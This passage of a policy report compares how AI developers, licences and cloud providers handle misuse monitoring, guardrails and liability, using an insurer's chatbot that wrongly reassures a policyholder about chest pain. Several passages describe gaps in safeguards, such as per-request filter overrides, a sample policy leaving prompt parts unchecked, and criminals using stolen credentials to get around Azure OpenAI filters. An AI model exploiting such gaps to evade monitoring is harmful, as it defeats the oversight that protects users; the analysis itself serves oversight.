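| Who stores the data? | The customer, or OpenAI with the data encrypted | The customer's cloud account, if the customer opts in |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer | The customer, if it opts in |
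| Who runs the detection? | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who receives the alert? | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who may read the content? | The customer; OpenAI staff if the customer shares it, apart from flagged images | The customer; no Anthropic staff if the customer opts for automated review |
| What if the customer does nothing? | OpenAI can act on its own signal | Anthropic has not explained |
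| Status in late 2026 | In use since September for approved customers | Phased rollout; zero data retention for eligible customers until then |

### When nobody acts on the alert

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that anyone sending private data to an AI service should know where the company stores it, how long it keeps it, and what it does with it. For safety, they should also know who acts when a search of the data finds misuse.

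Anthropic's design works well when the customer is the victim. A bank alerted to strange activity on an employee's account at three in the morning will want to close the account, and it knows better than Anthropic whether that employee works nights. The design probably also works when one employee is misusing the model, because most employers would rather stop the misuse than be blamed for it. It works badly when the customer is the abuser or doesn't read the alerts. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it receives a copy of the flag, or whether it would suspend a customer that ignored one. It quotes another customer who is pleased to control what happens after a detection, which suggests that customers mostly decide how to respond. If so, the main protection against a dishonest customer is checking eligibility at the start.

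OpenAI can restrict or close an account based only on a signal's category and severity, even if the customer never replies. But as the previous section showed, most signals may be false alarms because misuse is rare, and a "cyber, high" signal looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from a bank's own security testers. OpenAI could cut off an honest firm by mistake, and the firm's best way to clear itself would be to hand over the conversations it wanted to protect. OpenAI will probably be slow to act against large customers on such thin evidence.

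Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. As described, Anthropic's September system goes further than OpenAI's when every option is switched on, because the customer holds both. Gogia also said that zero data retention only moves the work of investigating incidents elsewhere. That is true of both systems, and a small firm without a security team may have nobody to read its alerts.

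An attacker who uses credentials stolen from two customers is harder to catch under either design, because each customer's storage holds only part of the evidence. A developer with one central archive could combine the evidence if it knew where to look. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its detection can join the records of separate customers, and doing so would be hard to reconcile with the promise that each customer controls its own data.

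None of this applies to the insurer's current setup, because the developer of its downloaded model neither runs the model nor sees how it is used. If the insurer switched to Claude through a cloud provider, with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards turned on, it would gain monitoring for stolen credentials, such as when a criminal takes over an administrator's login and uses the chatbot's access for malware. The monitoring would still not flag the chest-pain answer, because the policyholder was not misusing anything.

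### Claude and OpenAI models in the customer's building

In both of these systems the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, where the developer can at least attach a detector. Amazon's AI Factories service, which has offered Claude since the beginning of December, moves the machines into customers' data centres as well. Business Quarter reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available the same way. The customer supplies space and power but may not operate the equipment itself.

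Amazon says in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements. Сизов (2026) reports in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that Amazon also credits a new version of Nitro, the hardware that isolates customers' workloads, as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises for the first time. Security requirements can protect a model's weights from theft and a customer's data from prying without addressing misuse.

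AWS makes a stronger privacy promise for AI Factories than OpenAI does for Private Safety Processing. According to the AI Factories FAQ, neither AWS personnel nor AWS systems can log in to the machines, read their memory or reach data on encrypted storage. If that holds, no detector running outside the building can read the conversations. Any misuse monitoring has to run inside, either as part of the service that delivers the model or as something the customer sets up.

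It is not publicly clear whether such monitoring exists. As of June, before Claude joined the service, the FAQ covered encryption, access rights and staff clearances but had no entry on abuse detection or content filters. *Claude On Premises* (2026), a buyer's guide from the IT firm KBY Technologies, lists questions still open after the December announcement, including which logs and usage data leave the premises, how new Claude versions arrive, and who decides when to retire an old one. Teams call the model through the same Amazon Bedrock interface as in the cloud, so Bedrock's filters may well work there too, and AWS would presumably update them because it manages the service, but neither point is certain.

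The rules for Anthropic's strongest models make the gap more noticeable. AWS (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as a covered model, and covered models carry extra data retention, safety review and access policies "wherever they're offered". Yet Wheatley reports that Fable will be available in AI Factories in a limited number of regions, and that neither AWS nor Anthropic can reach the data there. Both statements can be true if the customer stores the records and Anthropic's detection runs inside the Factory. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards cover Claude on Amazon Bedrock, which AI Factories also use to deliver it.

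Even then, it matters where the customer stores its activity records. Anthropic names Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, as one option. AWS says that data stays within the AI Factory unless the customer chooses to connect to services in an AWS region, such as S3. A customer who copied the usual cloud set-up would therefore be sending its prompts out of the AI Factory for monitoring. AI Factories include a local version of S3, which may solve this if Anthropic's detector can work with it.

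Three designs seem possible on such machines. The detector could run locally and alert only the customer, as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards do. It could also send a category and severity out through the management link that connects each Factory to its AWS region, much as Private Safety Processing does. Or the developer could rely on the model's trained refusals and the contract, and do no monitoring. A customer should find out which design it is buying, because the third would leave its own staff to do all the searching for patterns of misuse.

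AWS also lets several organisations, such as the agencies of one government, share a Factory while keeping them separate from each other. If an intruder works through three of them, each sees at most its own part of the activity.

The best argument for installing a closed model in this way is that the customer might otherwise run an open-weight one. Сизов notes that companies increasingly run open-weight models on their own hardware, and that AI Factories bring Claude to places a closed model could not otherwise reach. A bank that must keep its data in-house can choose between Claude on machines that AWS operates and a downloaded model with whatever filters the bank adds itself. With Claude, there is at least a supplier who can send corrections. But the buyers with the strictest secrecy rules include governments, which are also among the users with the greatest power to do harm. Offering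 them the strongest models with the least outside scrutiny is a mistake unless the on-site monitoring is good and somebody independent can confirm that it is.

### Gemini with and without a connection

Google offered its models on-premises earlier through Google Distributed Cloud, its equivalent of AI Factories, which provides a set of Google's cloud services on hardware at the customer's site. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported in August 2025 that Gemini models were generally available on an air-gapped version and in preview on a connected one.

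According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, customers of the connected version buy and maintain hardware that Google has certified, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that whoever runs the physical computer cannot read it. All data stays on the premises. Google can therefore replace the model and any filter packaged with it, but this does not let it see the conversations. It is uncertain whether a classifier searches those conversations for patterns, and who would be told of a match.

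Sambi (2026), who heads the product at Google, writes that the air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies. Without a network connection, not even a category and a severity can leave the site. Google could install a detector before delivery that alerts the customer's own security staff. But until someone carried in an update, the detector would recognize only the kinds of abuse that Google understood when it packaged the software, while attackers elsewhere learn new methods every month. This may be acceptable for a closed network with few, vetted users, since the greater danger there is an insider, whom the customer's staff can question.

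An agent without a network connection cannot attack a stranger's website, which rules out some of the harms that monitoring should catch. It can still give bad advice, help with unlawful surveillance or write a harmful plan that someone carries out by hand.

### Keeping the model in the cloud

OpenAI took the opposite course with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. In late February 2026 the two agreed on the use of OpenAI's models in classified settings, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains why the company insisted on a cloud-only arrangement. OpenAI did not want the department to use its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions about people. It argued that it could independently check compliance with these limits only if it ran the safety systems itself, "including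 running and updating classifiers". It also kept the models off edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones) and placed engineers and safety researchers with security clearances alongside the department's users.

OpenAI said that other labs had reduced their guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a competitor's description, published when Anthropic had failed to reach a deal of its own. Even if it is unfair, a classifier on OpenAI's machines gives OpenAI some chance of noticing when the customer breaks a usage policy, which the policy alone does not. If the department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, and that would end the department's use because OpenAI still runs the model.

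It is less certain how much the classifiers can detect. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI published additional wording that rules out deliberate tracking of US persons, including with commercially purchased personal data. But if an analyst asks the model to find the people who appear in two lists of phone locations, the request looks the same whether the phones belong to Americans or to foreign soldiers, and whether or not a court has approved the search. Cleared staff with access to the context could find out, but only if they see that request among a great many and the department allows them to ask.

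Keeping the model off drones also doesn't stop an officer from using a cloud model to draw up a list of targets and passing it to a weapon that runs on other software. OpenAI's contract forbids the model from independently directing weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so that limit depends on how strict those rules are. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing.

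Customers object to depending on the supplier. A military that relies on a supplier's cloud lets that supplier's staff see its secrets and switch off a tool it may need in a crisis. The firms that protested against Anthropic's 30-day rule had much the same complaint, though their secrets were less sensitive. OpenAI responded to the military's case by putting people in the loop, but in August it promised its business customers that it would keep people out of it.

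If OpenAI's models do come to AI Factories, as Business Quarter reports, OpenAI will need another way to detect misuse. Unlike a drone, an AI Factory is still managed by AWS through a link to the cloud, so OpenAI might be able to send in new classifiers. But under AWS's promise, OpenAI could not read what those classifiers caught. It would have to rely on a short signal, if the customer and AWS allowed one out, or on the customer to report its own misuse.

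## What do model licences and developers' terms require of whoever runs the model?

A developer can attach conditions to its model even if it cannot see a customer's copy or switch it off. For downloaded weights, the conditions are in a licence, the text in which the owner permits others to copy, use and change them. For a closed model, they are in the customer's contract and in an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the contract makes binding. In 2026 Google and NVIDIA moved their main open-weight language models to licences with hardly any conditions on what the models write. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, by contrast, contain detailed rules for firms such as the health insurer.

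### Permissive licences

The MIT licence and Apache 2.0 are standard open-source licences that predate today's language models. They let anyone use, change and sell the material, as long as every copy keeps the licence text and copyright notices. OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's recent Qwen text models use one or the other, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co.

Neither the Apache licence nor the MIT licence forbids any use or requires any safeguard. A firm may train the refusals out of the model, put the result into a product for children and sell it without breaking either licence. Both supply the material "as is", with no warranty that it works or suits a purpose, and exclude the developer's liability. Apache ends a licensee's patent rights if the licensee sues over patents in the work, and MIT has no such clause. OpenAI adds a brief usage policy to gpt-oss that mainly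 requires users to follow laws that already apply to them.

Google released its Gemma models under its own terms until April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under the less strict Apache 2.0 licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as letting people build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

NVIDIA chose a newer licence, OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation (2026) released in May specifically for AI models. NVIDIA's August reference page, *LLM Info*, lists it for Nemotron 3 Ultra and every Nemotron 3.5 model. Later releases seem to use it too. NVIDIA announced two more models, Super VL and Bolt, in October (Briski, 2026), and Unsloth's repackaged copy of Bolt, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, is tagged OpenMDW-1.1.

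The new OpenMDW-1.1 licence places no restrictions or obligations on a model's outputs. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026), the Linux Foundation's legal chief, explains that ordinary open-source licences generally don't address outputs, while commercial providers had begun to restrict what customers do with them. The licence also expressly disclaims responsibility for the model's accuracy and for hidden defects, "whether or not discoverable". A licensee loses all its rights if it sues anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model, unless the other side sued first.

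Dolan was asking the Open Source Initiative, which approves licences as open source, to accept the text. The lawyer Chestek (2026, *For Approval*) objected on the same mailing list that a licensee could lose its entire business for failing at an impossible task. Chestek may have meant the clause that makes users solely responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model, which no ordinary firm could do for everything in a training set.

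### Extra conditions for large firms

Some developers add a paragraph to the MIT licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 (2025) requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Mistral AI's licence for Devstral 2 (2025), a coding model, grants no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, which must negotiate a commercial licence. Both licences keep MIT's warranty disclaimer, and neither lists forbidden uses.

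These additions protect the developer's brand or income, not the people who read the outputs. They still matter to the insurer, because a German statutory health fund typically takes in far more than $20 million a month. A revenue limit could therefore rule out a model that the insurer's programmers had assumed was free software.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

The older Gemma models remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*. Google forbids unlawful uses and any use listed in its Gemma Prohibited Use Policy, and makes users solely responsible for outputs. Anyone who distributes the model must include these restrictions as an enforceable provision in the agreement with the next user. Google's definition of distribution includes offering the model's functionality as a hosted web service. The insurer would therefore probably have to put the restrictions in the chatbot's terms of use,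 and policyholders would have to accept them before using it. After a breach, Google may end the agreement, and the insurer would then have to delete both the original model and its fine-tuned version.

Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an Acceptable Use Policy that bars, among other things, the unlicensed practice of medicine. Recent versions also forbid circumventing safety measures. Since Llama 3.2, Meta has not licensed its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. The Llama 4 models are all multimodal, so the German insurer could not run them, although its policyholders could use a product that a company outside the EU had built on them.

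OpenRAIL is a family of "responsible AI" licences that became widely known in 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion used one. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids, among other things, using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, and anyone who passes the model on must bind the next user to the same restrictions.

The exact wording matters. A chatbot that tells someone their chest pain can wait until Monday is clearly giving "medical advice", the term used in OpenRAIL's list. It is harder to decide whether the chatbot is practising medicine without a licence, because that depends on national rules about who may practise medicine and on whether software can do so at all.

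All the licences in the table supply the model "as is".

| Question | Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0, OpenMDW-1.1) | Modified MIT (Kimi K2, Devstral 2) | NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | Use-restricted (older Gemma, Llama, OpenRAIL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden uses | None | None, but large firms face conditions | Uses that conflict with NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms | A list, often including unlicensed medical practice or medical advice |
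| Duty to keep safeguards | None | None | Yes, or replace them with similar ones | Varies; recent Llama policies forbid circumvention |
| Duty towards later users | Pass on licence and notices | Pass on licence and notices | Pass on licence and a notice | Gemma and OpenRAIL: bind them to the same restrictions; Llama: pass on the agreement |
| What ends the licence | MIT: no clause; Apache: a patent suit ends patent rights; OpenMDW: a patent or copyright suit ends all rights | No clause on lawsuits | Weakening a guardrail without a substitute; a patent or copyright suit | Llama and Gemma: a breach, after which the firm must delete its copies |

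### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

NVIDIA went further than most developers in trying to make safeguards a condition of the licence, but has since largely given up. The Open Model License that NVIDIA (2024) published in June 2024 ended if the licensee started certain lawsuits, and the paragraph setting out this rule did not mention guardrails. By April 2025 NVIDIA had added that a licensee's rights end automatically if it bypasses, disables or weakens a safety guardrail contained in the model, with no exception for replacing one guardrail with another. In October 2025 NVIDIA relaxed the clause to let a licensee remove a guardrail if it puts in "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

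NVIDIA (2026) released its new Open Model Agreement in April without the clause, and OpenMDW-1.1 has no similar clause. NVIDIA did not withdraw the October 2025 licence, so the clause still applies to models under that licence. The terms for Nemotron 3 Super, released in March 2026, are less clear. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reported that users lose their rights to the model if they remove guardrails without replacing them. NVIDIA now lists Super under a differently named text, the Nemotron Open Model License, and a firm that runs Super should check that text.

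The clause covers anyone who reduces a guardrail's efficacy, whether or not they meant to. Trained refusals probably count as a guardrail "contained in the Model", though this isn't certain. If they do, fine-tuning on reassuring leaflets could have weakened them and ended the licence without anyone at the insurer noticing. The insurer could have argued that its guard model was a similar safeguard, but it would have had to show that a filter for insults and self-harm was appropriate for a chatbot that answers questions about chest pain, and it would probably have struggled to do so.

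### Which licence applies

A firm that reads only one licence may miss other terms that apply to the same model. The guard model Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety is released under the permissive OpenMDW-1.1 licence, but NVIDIA built it by fine-tuning a Gemma 3 model, so Google's terms and Prohibited Use Policy also apply. If the insurer paired it with a chat model under the MIT licence, the guard model would carry more restrictions than the chat model. NVIDIA's page for a Google model it hosts lists NVIDIA's own Open Model License as the governing text, and Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma policy as additional information.

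Models on public repositories often descend from several others. The blog Tianpan.co describes chains of three to five steps, in which one group trains a base model, another fine-tunes it and a third compresses it. A licence restriction on the base model can bind the firm that runs the final version, even if that version's page shows an MIT label. The blog cites a 2026 study of a major repository that found errors in the licence information of more than half the models and datasets.

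Even identifying the right licence can be difficult. According to NVIDIA, the download pages for several Nemotron models only link to a licence on another site, so its text can change while the model's files stay the same. The insurer should save a dated copy of each licence on the day it downloads the weights. Cooley also advises firms to check whether a licence treats customer-facing products differently from internal use, and to plan for changes in the terms.

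### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of business customers

The same model can come with different duties depending on who runs it. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what he was allowed to build with Gemma 4 and was told that access through Google's API falls under the company's API terms and Prohibited Use Policy. If he had downloaded the weights, only the Apache 2.0 licence would have applied. The prohibited uses are conditions of Google's service, where the company can suspend an account.

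OpenAI and Anthropic attach usage policies to their business contracts, and both policies include rules on health. Under the OpenAI policy that took effect in October 2025, customers may not provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also may not automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance and medicine, without human review. The policy also forbids circumventing OpenAI's safeguards.

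Anthropic's September 2025 policy is stricter for consumer products in areas the company classes as high-risk, including health care and insurance. A qualified professional must review the model's advice before it reaches the consumer, and the business must tell consumers that it is using AI. Anthropic also sets extra conditions for organisations that serve minors, and may expect measures such as content filtering and monitoring. These conditions could apply to the insurer too, because a family's health insurance usually covers the children.

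Both companies leave it to the customer to judge whether an answer is fit for its purpose, and hold the customer responsible for what its own users do. These duties concern results and review, and the policies do not specify how much filters must catch or how long logs must be kept. A business could therefore technically comply with a weak guard model and an inattentive reviewer.

The same rules would have less effect if the model ran on a customer's premises, where Anthropic may have no way to notice that medical answers are regularly being given without review.

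### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Meta once relied on its licence to reassure the US government. When a federal agency asked in 2024 about open models in areas such as health care and housing, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that Llama 2's policy prohibits. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, cite this as an example of misplaced confidence. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist and Mark Lemley a law professor, and they doubt that US courts would uphold many of these terms. Their reasoning has four main steps:

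1. A licence gives permission for something the owner could otherwise forbid. Copyright protects human expression, but a training program calculates the weights and the model generates the outputs, so there may be no copyright in either for the developer to license.
2. Without copyright, the developer has to sue for breach of contract. It must then show that the user agreed to the terms, which is difficult if the user only downloaded a file.
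3. Even a valid contract may fail because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to the same thing. A contract that controls copying of uncopyrightable material can look like private copyright.
4. A contract binds only those who made it. Somebody who gets the weights from a friend, or finds an output online, may never have agreed to anything.

Lemley and Henderson find limited help in other federal statutes, such as those against breaking digital locks and computer intrusion. They expect rules against misuse to fare better than clauses that stop customers from building competing models. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) highlights their charge that companies are hypocritical to train on the public's data as "fair use" and then forbid others to do the same to them.

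US courts disagree about the third step. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that came in the box with a telephone directory on disc, although phone numbers cannot be copyrighted. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law displaced its claim. A developer suing over model weights would want a court that follows *ProCD*.

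The argument is also mostly about American law. This kind of preemption comes from the relationship between US federal and state law, so it would not help a German insurer in a dispute under German law. A Munich court enforced the GPL, an open-source software licence, in 2004, which shows that conditions on a free download can bind a company in Germany. But that case concerned code written by people, and European copyright also requires a human author's creative choices. Europe's separate database right protects only collections whose items mean something individually, and a single model weight means nothing without the others.

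Developers' terms are easier to enforce for closed models. A bank that buys Claude or GPT-6 has usually signed a contract, pays for the service and could lose its account if it breaks the terms. This removes most of the doubts about consent and about whether the terms bind third parties, although preemption could still make the clauses on outputs harder to enforce.

Terms affect behaviour even if no court ever tests them, and this is the better reply to Henderson and Lemley. If a model's licence forbids medical advice, an insurer's legal department will probably reject the model without asking whether the licence is valid. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, see a danger in unenforceable terms. Their proposed reforms include voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of terms that courts would not enforce. Henderson and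 Lemley would prefer that statutes distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. They give good reasons for distrusting private rules, which can chill honest research and restrict competition, but they admit that developers would lose one of their few tools against misuse.

### Finding a breach and proving a loss

When Henderson and Lemley wrote their paper, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, had just brought a different kind of case. In December 2024 it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service, and a court let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft could trace the abuse because it happened on its own machines.

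When a firm downloads the weights, the developer has no such trail. It can check whether a product displays "Kimi K2", but nobody outside the firm can see whether a guardrail has been weakened. A breach might come to light through a whistleblower, a news report of an injury, or documents that a court orders the firm to produce. NVIDIA's licences and Google's Gemma terms give the developer no right to inspect a licensee's systems and do not require the licensee to keep logs or report incidents. Google reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but an ordinary weights file on someone else's server contains nothing that would let Google do so.

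A developer that did discover a breach would then have to decide whether to sue. It would have trouble showing that it had lost money, because it gave the model away. An order to stop using the model might be more useful, especially if the case was embarrassing, but anyone can download another model the same day. The use restrictions on open weights therefore have more effect on cautious firms, which are the least likely to need them, and probably do little to stop a determined abuser, even if Henderson and Lemley are wrong about copyright.

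### What the licence changes for the insurer

If the insurer chose gpt-oss or Gemma 4, the chest-pain answer would not breach the licence. The insurer would also have no claim against the developer under the licence, since it accepted the model as is. The insurer could decide whether to use a guard model, keep logs or involve a nurse. NVIDIA's older licences and its April 2026 agreement also require the licensee to cover NVIDIA's losses if a third party sues over the licensee's use of the model.

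The insurer would have breached the OpenRAIL licence the first time it answered a medical question, even if the answer was right. The developer would be unlikely to find out until the heart attack was reported in the news. The policyholder's family has no contract with the developer and probably could not sue under the licence, but their lawyer could use its ban on medical advice as evidence that the insurer had ignored a warning.

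Under Anthropic's policy, a nurse or doctor would have had to read the answer before the policyholder did. On a Friday night, that would have meant paying someone to be on call or having the chatbot refuse questions about symptoms and give the emergency number instead.

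## What do cloud providers and tooling vendors answer for?

Unlike the model's developer, the cloud provider and the guard model's vendor have the insurer as a paying customer. Either could agree to monitor the chatbot's output, but their standard terms mostly leave that to the insurer. The big cloud companies differ considerably in which protections they turn on for all customers.

### Shared responsibility

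Cloud companies split security work with their customers. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one computer among many customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it puts there. The split depends on the product. A firm that rents a virtual machine has to update the operating system, maintain its applications and configure the firewall. With a storage service, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer only has to manage its data and decide who can access it.

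A model on a well-secured server can still give a wrong answer about chest pain. Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that uses it, and the way people use the application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. The platform needs a safety system that filters harmful prompts and outputs, and Microsoft has built one into Azure OpenAI, where it runs the model itself. On rented machines the customer runs the platform, so by the same logic the customer has to supply the filter.

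AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts AI projects into five scopes, from using a public chatbot (scope 1) to training a model from scratch (scope 5). The insurer is in scope 4 because it fine-tuned somebody else's model. AWS advises firms in that position to check the legal terms of both the service and the model's developer.

Google prefers the phrase "shared fate", meaning it stays involved after the handover by providing secure default settings, templates and advice. Its defaults for text are still fairly loose. For Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, Google leaves the adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content off unless the customer turns them on, though it keeps a few fixed protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material. A firm buying Gemini 4 should check whether these settings still apply.

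### When the cloud provider runs the model

Microsoft has the strictest defaults of the three. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure OpenAI checks prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything it rates medium or high. Filters against jailbreaks and reproducing protected text and code are also on by default. Any customer can make the four main filters stricter or looser, but switching them off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft is not accepting new ones.

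A programmer can, however, name a different filter configuration in a single request, which overrides the deployment-wide setting for that request. An auditor who looks only at the deployment's settings could be wrong about which filter checked a particular answer.

The default filters probably wouldn't stop the chest-pain answer. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* defines self-harm mainly by the intention to hurt oneself, which false reassurance doesn't involve. Microsoft also offers a groundedness filter, a preview feature that is off by default, to detect answers that the source documents don't support. It might not have helped either, because a dangerous answer would count as grounded if it repeated a sentence like "most chest pain is harmless" from one of the insurer's leaflets.

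On Amazon Bedrock, the general-purpose filters don't exist until the customer creates them. A Bedrock guardrail can combine content filters, forbidden topics, word lists, filters for personal data and checks against source documents, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). Forbidden topics would suit the insurer best, because it could describe "advice on whether symptoms can wait" in its own words. Since April 2026, a company's central administrators have been able to impose one guardrail on every account in the organisation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). If a department has its own guardrail, Bedrock applies both and enforces the stricter rule where they differ.

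Departments using AWS's guardrail can mark which part of a prompt it should check, leaving the rest unchecked. AWS tells administrators to prevent this by setting an option to "ignore". But in a draft from January, the sample policy beside that advice sets the option to "honor", so copying the sample still lets departments leave part of a prompt unchecked.

Microsoft also searches for repeated abuse in the traffic of the models it sells directly. Software flags suspicious patterns and may select a sample of prompts and answers, which another AI model reviews, followed by Microsoft employees if necessary. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees work there. Microsoft does not make the text available to OpenAI. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of storage and human review, but automated checks may continue, and Microsoft may restrict a customer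 whose traffic suggests severe abuse. Microsoft notifies customers of suspected abuse, expects a response, and may suspend or end their access if they don't address the problem.

AWS commits to less, writing in a security blog post that Bedrock "might implement" automated detection of breaches of AWS's policies or the model developer's. AWS may then ask the customer for an explanation, and may suspend access if it gets no answer. Amazon is more definite about child abuse images, saying that Bedrock automatically detects, rejects and reports known ones.

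### The same model on rented machines

Firms can often use the same model through a managed service or deploy it on machines they rent. AWS, for example, has offered OpenAI's gpt-oss through Bedrock for the first option and SageMaker for the second since the model's release in August 2025. AWS's organisation-wide guardrail applies only to Bedrock calls. It doesn't cover a model on SageMaker or a plain virtual machine unless the firm's programmers send the text to the guardrail.

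Microsoft offers three ways to deploy a model. It lists content filtering for standard deployments and for serverless endpoints, where it hosts the model and typically charges by the amount of text. It lists none for managed compute, which runs the model on machines dedicated to one customer. Serverless customers can turn the filter off when they deploy the model or later, without the approval that Azure OpenAI requires. The serverless filter works only if programmers call the model through the interface Microsoft built the filter for. Microsoft leaves managed compute customers to send text to its separate filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, and to pay for that service.

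Microsoft's managed compute has no built-in filters, whether the customer or Microsoft runs the machines. The customer manages them in the older version of the service. In a newer version, now in public preview, Microsoft runs the machines, builds and patches the serving software and stores the weights, while the customer mostly just picks the model, the type of chip and a ready-made configuration. A firm could easily assume that the newer service also checks the model's answers.

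Microsoft screens the open models in this newer service in five stages. It picks popular models, checks their licences and looks for hidden code, scans the serving software for security flaws, stores the weights, and tests that each model runs properly. None of these stages tests whether the models' answers are safe.

The table compares the main routes.

| Question | Bedrock | Azure OpenAI, standard | Azure, serverless | Azure, managed compute | Rented AWS machines |
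| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are content filters on by default? | No; the firm creates them | Yes, from medium severity | Yes, from medium severity | No | No |
| Who can switch them off? | The firm; its administrators can lock them | The firm, with Microsoft's approval | The firm | Nothing to switch off | Nothing to switch off |
| Does the provider look for abuse? | Perhaps, automatically | Yes, with human review if needed | Microsoft describes none | Microsoft describes none | Perhaps, for some of Amazon's own models |
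| Who must act on a warning? | The firm, or it may lose access | The firm, or it may lose access | The firm, on blocked text | The firm, if it adds a filter | The firm, if it adds a filter |

The narrow exception in the last column covers models built with Nova Forge, Amazon's programme for customising its Nova models. In *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to run automated classifiers when customers deploy these models. No person reviews the text, and SageMaker doesn't store it. The exception would not cover an open-weight model from another developer.

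The contracts follow the same division. AWS's service terms class the output of its AI services as the customer's own content. For serverless endpoints, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* refers customers to the model's licence for the developer's accountability for outputs, and under a permissive licence the developer accepts none.

Under the same service terms, a customer that hires AWS's own consultants, AWS Professional Services, is still solely responsible for testing and deploying whatever they deliver, including AI systems, and for deciding whether it is ready. If the work was unprofessional and the customer complains in writing within 90 days, AWS will redo it or refund the fees. The customer has no other remedy.

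### Serving engines, runtimes and filters

A serving engine is the program that loads a model's weights and answers requests. vLLM, a popular open-source engine, is licensed under Apache 2.0, so its contributors supply it "as is" and exclude liability. In the documentation, they promise speed and compatibility with common programming interfaces. vLLM has no content filter and keeps no archive of conversations for a reviewer to search. Unless the operator sets a key, it accepts requests from anyone who can reach it over the network. By default it sends its developers anonymous usage statistics about the hardware and type of model, but not the prompts.

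Apache 2.0 lets anyone who redistributes the software sell a warranty or support on their own behalf, which allows for commercial packages such as NVIDIA's NIM. Firms can install NIM, which bundles a model with a serving engine, on their own servers, and paying customers get support and security updates. NVIDIA still supplies the product "as is" under its standard software licence, and firms have to add NVIDIA's filters as separate components.

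The newer version of Azure managed compute is also a packaged runtime, although Microsoft hosts it. It uses vLLM for most large language models. Microsoft promises to build, scan, sign and patch the software, and installs security fixes without the customer redeploying anything. The product is in preview, so it has no service-level agreement (a promise about availability), and Microsoft advises against using it in production.

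Azure AI Content Safety can check text from a model running anywhere, so the insurer could use it in place of its guard model. Its usual configuration covers the same four categories as Azure OpenAI's filter, blocks text rated medium severity or higher, and also misses false reassurance. Microsoft's service-level agreements for Azure cover availability, so a filter that answers every request on time could meet them even if it misses half the harmful ones. A buyer who wants Microsoft to commit to a detection rate would have to negotiate it.

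These vendors do answer for security flaws, at least commercially. If someone breaks into the insurer's server through an outdated runtime, there is a clear question about who should have installed the patch. But a wrong answer about chest pain involves no flaw in the runtime, which delivered exactly the text the model generated.

### What model repositories remove

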